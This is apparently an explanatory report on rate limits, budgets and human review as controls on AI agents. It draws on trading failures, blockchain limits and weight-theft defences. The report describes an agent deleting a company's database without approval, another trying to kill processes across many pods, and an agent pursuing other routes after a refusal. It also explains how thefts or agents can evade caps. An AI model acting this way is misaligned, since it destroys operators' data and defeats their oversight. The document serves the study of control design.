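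The comparison favours short runs in one respect, because it leaves out the need to pick the right answer from the ten. Tests can do this for a program, but there may be no such check for a medical answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the difficulty of picking the right answer as the main limit on running many attempts, and finds that long single runs reach a plateau.

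When solutions can be checked reliably, several short runs can be much better than one long run. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks whose solutions a program could score. On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes and worked for 6 hours each, for the same total of 12 hours, scored 5.4 points higher on average than a single 6-hour agent.

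Adding independent runs also has diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N runs is expected to score about μ + σ√(2 ln N). Going from 50 runs to 100 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the experiments, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the gain that 100 did.

Teams of ten that shared notes kept improving for longer. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten such teams scored on average 27% higher across the tasks than the best of 100 separate agents. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

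Restarting can waste progress, however. *EdgeBench* reports that continuous work did better than independent restarts. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate what would happen if the software stopped a working agent after 10% of its time and gave the rest to a new one. The score fell by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Starting a new agent only after the first had quit raised the scores by 4.4 and 3.5 points, mainly by using time the first agent had left unused.

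Concentrating computation in one run helps when later steps depend on earlier ones, until that run stops making progress. Splitting the same amount of computation across ten parallel runs can finish it in a tenth of the time, but only if the cap lets the agent use ten times as many tokens a minute. Under a shared rate limit with no stored allowance, the ten runs together take as long as the single one. A deep token bucket, which stores a large unused allowance, would let the agent start all ten at once. Banking therefore helps whenever a faster answer is useful, even without a contest or deadline.

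### The case for each side

The best argument that caps merely reschedule work is that long jobs have become cheap and quick. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original program in training, which could have made the job easier.

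Suppose an operator had capped that agent at $100 a day and let it pause without losing its work. Spending at an even rate, it would have used up each day's allowance in under six hours and finished early on the third day, about 51 hours after starting. The cap would more than triple the time, but the agent would still be many times faster than a person. Falling prices would shorten the delay unless the operator lowered the cap.

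A total budget of $100 would have stopped the same job at about 40% of its cost, which is one reason to doubt that caps always cause only delay. Some tasks also require a minimum amount of output, however skilled the agent is. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a programmer has to write out at least a concise version of the program. By contrast, a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single token.

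One argument that rate limits also constrain agents is that circumstances usually change during a long delay. MirrorCode's public ranking allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. An agent must average almost a million tokens a minute to use all the tokens in that time. At 100,000 a minute, it could use only a tenth of them in a week and would need ten weeks to use them all. By then, a customer may have bought another product or a newer model may have done the job.

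Both arguments are right about some tasks. The formula from *EdgeBench* supports the first, because under the formula slowing an agent doesn't change its eventual score. AISI's results support the second when the work has to end at a fixed time, because agents given a twentieth of the tokens could only manage tasks a seventh as long. Which argument applies to a task depends on what ends the agent's chance to act, and when.

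### What a rate limit does to different tasks

If a task has no deadline, a rate limit only delays the result. This is usually the case for translating an archive or rewriting an old program, and it was the case for AISI's simulated attacks because nobody was defending the networks. Some tasks have deadlines that are easy to miss. For example, a login may expire after an hour, or the data may change before a slow agent finishes reading it.

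When a task has a fixed deadline, the loss from a cap depends on whether partly finished work is useful. In the running example, an agent with ten minutes to send 2,000 meeting reminders can send only 900 under the cap, but those 900 people still benefit. An agent that has to move 2,000 linked records before a system shuts down may achieve nothing by moving 900.

In a contest, an agent's success depends on its speed relative to its opponent's. Suppose two agents race to claim items from a shared stock, each taking up to 20 a second, and only one is limited by the token bucket from the running example. With 500 items, each agent gets 250, because the stock runs out before the capped agent's permits do. With 2,000, the capped agent gets about 381 and its opponent about 1,619.

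Saved permits help the capped agent a lot here. If it starts the race for 500 items with an empty bucket, it gets only about 24. Capping both agents equally restores an even split but makes the race longer. With 2,000 items and two full buckets, each agent gets 1,000 in just under 12 minutes.

Speed isn't decisive in every contest. AlphaStar's rating barely changed when DeepMind halved the cap it trained under, because the lower cap still let it act as often as it needed to. Speed may matter more when an attacker faces an active network defender, who can close off the attacker's route at any time. AISI has results only for undefended networks, so they don't measure how much a rate limit would hinder an attacker on a defended one. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

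A rate limit on actions has no effect when an agent needs only one action to do harm, such as publishing a confidential file. But the agent may still need many tokens to find the file or work out how to access it. On Humanity's Last Exam, giving an answer takes one action, yet the larger token budget raised success by 12 points. A token cap can therefore stop an agent from reaching the decisive action when a cap on actions would not.

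## How much harm a capped agent can do before it is stopped

A rate limit can slow a harmful agent enough for someone to stop it. If people take time T to notice the problem and stop the agent, a token bucket allows at most b + rT actions in that time, the same bound as for any burst. In the running example, the bucket holds b = 300 permits and gains r = 1 per second, so the agent can take at most 360 actions in one minute and 900 in ten.

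| Time until someone stops the agent | From stored permits | From new permits | Most actions with the cap | Most actions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 60 | 360 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 300 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 600 | 900 | 12,000 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 3,600 | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| 8 hours | 300 | 28,800 | 29,100 | 576,000 |

Most of the actions come from stored permits if T is shorter than b/r, which is five minutes here, and from the refill if T is longer. Halving the bucket's depth cuts the one-minute figure from 360 to 210 but barely changes the eight-hour figure. Halving the refill rate instead cuts the eight-hour figure to 14,700 but the one-minute figure only to 330. Depth therefore matters most when someone is watching the agent live, and the refill rate when the agent runs overnight. For about the first 16 seconds, the cap prevents nothing because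 the agent can't act fast enough to use up its permits.

T starts at the first harmful action, not the first alert. It includes the time people take to work out what is wrong and reach someone who can switch the agent off.

A slower agent may also take longer to attract attention. Suppose staff notice a fault only after the agent has sent 500 wrong emails, and then need ten minutes to stop it. Starting with a full bucket, the agent sends 1,100 emails. Halving the refill rate lowers the total only to 800, because the agent still sends 500 before staff notice. Without a cap, the total would be 12,500, so the cap still prevents most of the damage.

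### One action can be enough

The most harm the agent can do before someone stops it is b + rT times the most harm one action can do. If a wrong email costs a business at most $2, 900 of them cost at most $1,800. But if a single action can destroy the business's records, the number of further actions hardly matters.

On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It did so with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent had been doing a routine task and chose the deletion to fix a problem, without anyone's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

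PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By then the deletion was long over, and even a cap of one action a day would have allowed it.

Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access key on disk and used it to call an older programming interface. That interface carried out deletions immediately, while Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo them. Railway later recovered the data. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also be reversible for 48 hours. An agent can still make as many deletions as before, but a customer who responds within ten minutes, as Crane did, can now undo them.

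One command can also affect many machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, but a limiter that counted commands would probably have allowed them.

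### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In an opposite example, from stock trading, each action did little harm but a machine took millions of them. On August 1, 2012, a fault in the order-routing software of Knight Capital, a US broker, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

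The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of its old features used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003, then moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the feature. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, a setting meant for the new code activated the old feature on that server. The counter had acted as a total budget for each order, and without it the server kept sending orders.

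Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. It lost an average of about $115 per trade, or about $10 million a minute.

A rate limit is well suited to this kind of fault. Under the cap in the running example, the software could have made only 3,000 trades in 45 minutes, which would have cost $345,000 at the same average loss per trade. But Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so it couldn't have done its normal business under such a cap.

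A total budget for each customer order would have interfered much less. The faulty orders averaged about 19,000 trades each. A limit of 100 trades per order would have allowed 21,200 trades in total, for a loss of about $2.4 million. This loss estimate is rough because Knight's own trades moved the prices of many shares, so the average loss per trade might have been different with fewer trades.

Knight's staff could have acted sooner. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually review such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second. The monitoring software didn't display the limit, send alerts or block orders, so staff had to know the limit and act on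 it themselves.

Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old feature on those servers too. The bound b + rT holds only if the limiter keeps working while people intervene. Knight had no limiter at that point in its system, so a mistaken repair could increase the rate of trading as well as prolong it.

### Order throttles and stop functions

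The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010, and it later found that Knight had violated it. According to guidance from the SEC's staff, brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over preset credit or capital thresholds. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

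Firms still misapply the rule. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule* for relying on several separate control systems without adding up the results. One example is failing to check a customer's total messages across connections and trading venues. A customer could then send far more messages than any one counter records, much as people can multiply an allowance by opening extra accounts.

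The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the number of messages they send, as well as the size and value of each order. They must also count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

This throttle has no automatic refill, so the number of repetitions doesn't grow with T. If the preset number is 300, the system stops at 300 whether staff respond in ten minutes or the next morning. The token bucket in the running example would let through 29,100 actions in an eight-hour night. But a system working correctly also stops at the preset number and stays off until someone arrives.

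The European Commission's regulation also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. Firms need this because orders an algorithm has already sent could still lead to trades after it is switched off. An AI agent can leave similar work behind, such as scheduled emails or jobs on other machines, so T doesn't end until someone has cancelled those as well.

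ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out how the EU's financial markets regulator expects firms to apply these limits. A trader shouldn't be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. When an algorithm splits an order, the firm should also check the running total against the original order, a check that Knight's old feature had lost.

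The rules haven't ensured good controls. The European regulation was already in force when Nordic markets had a flash crash in 2022. ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls after the crash. Most firms had controls, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

### Limiting the value moved

Some systems for moving assets between blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, use a token bucket to limit the total value transferred instead of the number of transfers. Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* describes a version in which each transfer uses up capacity equal to its size, and the system rejects any transfer larger than the capacity available. One transfer of $1 million therefore uses as much capacity as a thousand transfers of $1,000.

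The bucket's depth is then the largest sudden loss the owner is prepared to risk. According to Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview*, the limits are meant to prevent single large transfers from draining funds, limit exposure during incidents and give operators time to react. The *CCIP v1.6.0 RateLimiter Library API Reference* says the limits use token buckets, which operators can set to count either units of an asset or their value in dollars.

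An attacker can take everything in a full bucket at once, then take the refill for as long as the theft continues. Hyperlane's *Rate Limited ISM*, which documents a similar limit, leaves out the refill when it says that an attacker who exploits a flaw or obtains a leaked key can take at most the maximum capacity before all transfers fail. If a bucket holds $1 million and refills at $100 a second, the attacker can take $1 million at once, $1.36 million within an hour and $9.64 million within a day. The owner has to pause transfers to keep the loss near $1 million.

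The loss can also be larger if the attacker has several buckets to drain. Chainlink keeps separate limits for each connected blockchain. If a pool holds at least $10 million in assets and connects to ten blockchains, each with $1 million in its outgoing bucket, an attacker who can use all ten routes can take $10 million immediately.

A small bucket depth slows down honest customers, because they have to split any transfer larger than the depth and wait between parts. An attacker who empties a bucket also blocks everyone else's transfers until it refills.

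Counting value works well for transfers because the software can check the amount before allowing one, and the amount is a good measure of the possible loss. A deletion request includes no such figure, so Railway's system could not determine from the agent's request how much the PocketOS database was worth to its owner.

### Slow leaks of data

Limits on outgoing data help protect an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, explains that because the files are very large, limiting the rate of outgoing traffic makes them harder to steal. A thief needs either a long time or an unusually fast flow of data, and Anthropic's security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

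Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 11.6 days at one megabyte a second. If the company noticed and stopped the slower theft after one day, the thief would have 86 gigabytes, or about 9% of the weights, which isn't enough to run the model. If nobody noticed, the thief would eventually have all of them. The depth of the bucket hardly matters for such a long transfer, so the protection depends on the refill rate and on how soon someone notices.

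A thief can also stay well below the limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take 116 days but would be harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. A limit prevents this only if it is low enough to make even an unnoticed theft impractically slow. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected to reach limits low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, so it evidently hadn't reached them yet.

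The method protects small secrets much less well. A one-megabyte file of passwords would take one second to send out under the tighter limit. Anthropic's accompanying report lists bandwidth controls alongside other measures, including restricting which software staff computers can run and requiring two people to authorise certain access.

### How bursts delay review

An operator may also have people check an agent's actions one by one. Suppose reviewers can check c actions a minute. If c is at least the refill rate, the queue never holds more than b actions and none waits longer than b/c minutes. In the running example the agent can average 60 actions a minute, so reviewers who check 75 a minute can keep up. But after a full burst, the last action waits up to four minutes.

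The backlog lasts much longer than that. If the agent continues at 60 actions a minute after the burst, the reviewers reduce the queue by only 15 a minute and need about 20 minutes to clear it. If they can clear only 60 a minute, the queue stays at nearly 300 until the agent slows down.

When the agent has to wait for approval before each action, the backlog only delays its work. When reviewers check actions afterwards, the backlog adds to T. If a harmful action comes at the end of the burst, reviewers may not look at it for four minutes, and the agent can take another 240 actions in that time.

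One person could not review 75 actions a minute, since that leaves 0.8 seconds for each. If a careful check takes ten seconds, the operator needs 13 reviewers to keep up. One reviewer could handle an average of six actions a minute and would take 50 minutes to check a burst of 300. A reviewer who has to work faster than that will probably check less carefully.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

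The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The table gives the average number of dangerous requests a reviewer would approve before catching one, assuming the reviewer has the same chance of catching each.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands caught | Average number approved first |
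|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | About 5 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 6.4 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | About 19 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.1 |

The true numbers could be higher, because someone who fails to recognise a dangerous command once may well miss it again. But the testers had no projects of their own at stake and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Even so, these factors could not easily account for a difference as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

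Data from ordinary use also suggests that people often approve requests by habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can be critical when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users turn off permission requests from the start, so a calculation of how long reviewers take doesn't apply to those sessions.

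Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate how careless they are.

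Reviewers may also lack the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. More time to review such a request would help little unless the reviewer opened the script.

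Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the agent either. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. So each refusal can produce more requests to review, and T continues until someone blocks every route or stops the agent.

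Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. As with the European trading throttle, a count of suspicious events brings in a person. But this may happen late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's study caught the fewest dangerous commands. Users may pay more attention to a request after hours without one than to the fiftieth in a row, but the study didn't test that.

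## Choosing a cap that leaves less room for bursts

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an operator has good reason to choose a cap that restrains the agent before anyone reviews its actions. In the running example, the agent can act 20 times a second, and its token bucket holds 300 permits and gains one a second. The table compares that cap with four others that allow the same average rate over the long run. The last two columns show how long legitimate work takes when the bucket starts full.

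| Cap | Most actions in one minute | Most actions in eight hours | Burst of 200 calls | Job of 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 300 | 360 | 29,100 | 10 seconds | 1,700 seconds |
| Depth 190 | 250 | 28,990 | 10 seconds | 1,810 seconds |
| Depth 30 | 90 | 28,830 | 170 seconds | 1,970 seconds |
| Depth 300, plus a second bucket (2 a second, depth 5) | 125 | 29,100 | 98 seconds | 1,700 seconds |
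| One-second gap between actions | About 60 | 28,800 | 199 seconds | 1,999 seconds |

The eight-hour figures barely differ, so limiting overnight harm takes a lower refill rate or a total budget.

### A shallower bucket

Cutting the depth from 300 to 30 removes three quarters of the one-minute exposure and makes the long job only 16% longer. Short bursts slow down much more. Few people will care whether the long job takes 28 minutes or 33, but someone waiting for an agent to search 200 files will notice if it takes nearly three minutes instead of ten seconds.

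An operator who knows the largest burst an agent normally needs can start by cutting the bucket's depth to what that burst requires, which has almost no effect on the agent's normal work. For the ten-second burst of 200 calls, a depth of 190 permits is enough because ten new permits arrive during the burst.

### How bursty ordinary work is

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. The agents made about 430,000 tool calls. The median user request led to two calls and the average request to 10.8. About one request in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred to 113 or more.

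Agents spent 92.3% of the session time waiting for a person. They made about one tool call every five minutes averaged over whole sessions, but one every 24 seconds while working on a request. That is 12 times as fast, so an operator who sets the refill rate near the long-run average needs a deep bucket to avoid slowing normal work.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a day's records from 35,037 sessions with a programming agent. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. In the running example, a one-minute pause adds 60 permits and a five-minute pause fills an empty bucket. Ordinary pauses therefore build up enough permits for a large burst, even if the agent doesn't plan one.

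An operator can use figures like these to choose a cap. A cap of 113 saved permits would cover all the calls in 99% of the requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded, even if they came all at once. With that cap and one new permit every ten seconds, the agent could still work continuously at its usual pace. It could take at most 119 actions in one minute and 2,993 in eight hours, compared with 360 and 29,100 in the running example.

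Those settings would suit one agent of this kind, used by one developer at a time. The logs come largely from research work, and each shell command in them counts as one call, however much it does. If the limiter counted each operation inside a script, the agent would need a larger allowance.

Tasks that software starts automatically may need less room for bursts. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million model requests from a platform for general-purpose agents. Automatic triggers started 36% of the tasks, and these were spread more evenly over the day than the tasks people started. 99% of the automatic tasks needed 16 model requests or fewer, while the same share of tasks started by people needed up to 39. Often nobody is waiting for an automatic task to finish, so the delays from a shallower bucket do less harm.

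However, an operator shouldn't base a cap on the typical session. The median session on that platform made two model requests, while the busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests. A cap well above what most sessions need could still slow down the few that make most of the requests.

### Why speed doesn't identify harm

An agent that reads 200 files can make its calls at exactly the same times as one that sends 200 wrong emails, so a limiter that measures only speed has to treat them the same.

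Even if harmful work were always fast, most alarms would be false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful requests always lead to at least 113 calls, as 1% of all requests do. The limiter would flag about 100 of every 10,000 requests, and only one of those would be harmful. In practice, the limiter would also miss harmful work that takes few calls, such as the single call that deleted PocketOS's database.

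### A second bucket or a fixed gap

Adding the second bucket in the table lowers the number of actions possible in one minute to 125, not far above the 90 possible with a depth of 30. The burst of 200 calls takes 98 seconds, compared with 170 at a depth of 30, and the job of 2,000 actions takes no longer than it did originally.

The protection lasts only about five minutes, though, so this design suits an operator who can respond quickly. A short sliding window, such as DeepMind's limit of 22 actions in five seconds for AlphaStar, works similarly.

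A fixed gap of one second gives the lowest one-minute exposure in the table, but it slows the burst of 200 calls the most.

Such a gap would hardly slow many programming agents. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the model typically took about five seconds to write its output on each pass of the loop, and 90% of passes included no more than two tool calls. A one-second gap would usually have delayed the second call by a second at most. The delay would be much longer for an agent that reads hundreds of small files in parallel.

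### Expiry of unused allowance

Suppose each permit in the running example expires after 60 seconds and the agent always uses its oldest permit first. The agent can hold at most the 60 permits that arrived in the last minute, so the limiter works exactly like a bucket with a depth of 60. In general, if permits arrive steadily at rate r and expire after time L, the effective depth is rL.

Expiry is more useful when allowance arrives in large amounts, like the resets that Codex users can save. If a company gave each user one reset a week and each reset expired after 30 days, a user could hold at most five. But expiry also gives users an incentive to use up allowance just before it expires, which can itself cause a burst.

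### One cap for all of an owner's agents

Twenty agents with separate buckets can together take 7,200 actions in a minute. If they instead share one bucket that still holds 300 permits but gains 20 a second, the average allowance per agent stays the same, but the group can take at most 1,500 actions in a minute. The agents are unlikely to all need a burst at once, so 300 shared permits may well be enough.

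But one busy agent can use up the others' allowance. An operator can prevent this by also limiting each agent individually. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example for Amazon's AgentCore gateway, which passes requests from users and agents to tools and models. A group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and each user can make at most 20. Five users at their individual limits can still use up the group's allowance.

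A shared cap also depends on knowing who owns each agent. If an agent calls tools with credentials that carry its user's identity, the gateway counts the calls towards that user's limits. If the agent obtains its own credentials, those limits no longer apply, and the operator has to add a limit for the agent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. That would let a limiter add up usage across all of a department's agents. It wouldn't help against someone who opens accounts under false names.

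### Heavier charges for riskier actions

An operator can require more permits for actions that are more likely to do harm. If reading a file uses one permit and sending an email uses ten, the agent in the running example can send 36 emails in a minute instead of 360, but can still read files as fast as before. The drawback is that sending 200 legitimate emails takes 1,700 seconds instead of ten.

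With a single bucket and different charges, heavy use of one kind of action can also leave too few permits for unrelated work. After sending 30 emails in quick succession, the agent would have almost no permits left for reading the replies. A separate bucket for emails avoids this. The operator also has to keep each charge no higher than the bucket's depth, because an agent whose bucket has a depth of 30 could never take an action that requires 100 permits.

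To decide how much each action counts against the cap, an operator has to judge which actions are risky. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check the work. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

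Dayos used the scores to decide how much freedom to give the agent, but an operator could also use them to decide how much each action counts toward the cap. Some actions are too dangerous to control this way. Others, such as shell commands that combine several operations, are hard to classify in advance.

### A pause for approval

Like the European trading throttle, a limiter can stop an agent after a set number of actions until a person approves more. If the limit is 100 actions and approval takes two minutes, the burst of 200 calls takes 130 seconds, which is less time than it takes with a depth of 30. But if the agent reaches the limit at night and nobody is available to approve more, the job may wait until morning.

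The count that triggers a pause should include every action since the last approval, not only those in the past minute. An agent working steadily at 60 actions a minute would never trigger a pause set at 100 a minute, but it would take 28,800 actions in eight hours.

The cap also determines how often the limiter interrupts people. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, a pause after 30 calls within a request would have affected about one request in ten, or roughly one per session, since the average session had about nine requests. A pause after 113 calls would have affected about one request in every eleven sessions.

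Reviewers may pay closer attention when they are interrupted less often, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who almost never refuses, or who answers within a second, may be approving requests out of habit.

### What GitHub and Amazon let operators set

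GitHub combines several of these designs in its system for running agents automatically. The agents can only read, and any changes go through a separate stage that checks, records and limits them. By default, a run can assign work to only one other agent and start only one further workflow, though an operator can raise these limits.

The limit of one prevents exponential growth, which a fixed gap alone would not. Suppose each agent starts three more, at 10, 20 and 30 seconds after its own start, and each new agent does the same. After 100 seconds there would be 600 agents, including the first, even though every agent had kept to the gap. GitHub also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, and stops an agent's work after 20 minutes unless the operator changes the setting. Operators can require a person's approval before an agent's output starts another workflow.

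GitHub's limit on how often a user can start a workflow lets an operator set the number of runs, from one to ten, and the length of the window, up to three hours. The operator can therefore effectively choose how large a burst to allow. Five runs an hour and one run every 12 minutes allow the same average rate, but the first setting lets a user start all five together.

AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes the limits operators can set on Amazon's AgentCore gateway: requests per second or minute, tokens per minute, and requests in progress at once. For a request limit, the operator sets a rate and a period but can't set the burst size separately. An average of one request a second can therefore be set as one per second, which leaves little room for bursts, or as 60 per minute, which may allow 60 at once. Microsoft likewise describes limits in queries or tokens per minute for its Azure Databricks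 gateway. Amazon's older API Gateway, a more general product, has separate settings for rate and burst.

An AgentCore operator can partly make up for this by combining limits. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that a request has to pass every limit that applies to it. For example, an operator could allow each caller 60 requests a minute and each tool two requests a second. An agent that can make 20 requests a second would then need about 30 seconds, instead of three, to use all 60 requests on one tool.

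These limits don't help much with slow, steady harm, because the longest period is a minute. If rates have to be whole numbers, the lowest limit above zero is one request a minute, which still allows 1,440 a day. An operator who wants to hold an agent to 100 emails a day needs a separate counter.

Setting a caller's rate to zero blocks it completely, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway. An agent with the cap in the running example could take 330 actions in that time, so an operator who relies on a zero rate as an emergency stop has to include the delay in the response time.

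If the limiting service fails, the gateway lets requests through. AWS therefore warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. This default keeps legitimate work going during a fault, but it also removes the cap. For approvals, IMDA recommends the opposite default, refusing actions when the approval system fails or reviewers can't be reached.

### Official guidance

Two official documents from May 2026 recommend rate limits for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends them to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity. IMDA recommends them to prevent excessive use of tools. Neither recommendation gives a figure or distinguishes average use from bursts.

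That distinction matters for the agencies' first aim because a token bucket doesn't interrupt a long task that stays below the refill rate, whereas a time limit or a total budget does.

Both documents treat rate limits as one control among many. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend monitoring that raises an alert or pauses the agent when its behaviour is unusual. If an agent normally works in bursts, that monitoring would have to consider more than speed.

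### Matching the cap to its purpose

An operator who has several of the purposes below will need several caps.

| Purpose | Quantity to limit | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a server | Requests per second and requests in progress | Shallow bucket and a limit on simultaneous requests |
| Share capacity fairly | Use by each owner, across all their agents | Shared cap, with a smaller one for each agent |
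| Control a bill | Total cost | Total budget in money |
| Keep an agent slow enough to follow | Actions in any few seconds | Fixed gap or short sliding window |
| Limit harm before someone responds within minutes | Harmful effects in a burst | Shallow bucket that counts effects |
| Limit harm overnight | Total harmful effects since the last check | Total budget, or a pause for approval |
| Stop agents from multiplying | New agents that each agent can start | Fixed maximum, such as one |
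| Slow the theft of large files | Data sent out per day | Low refill rate, with monitoring |
| Prevent one disastrous action | Which actions the agent may take at all | Restricted permissions, approval and a way to undo |
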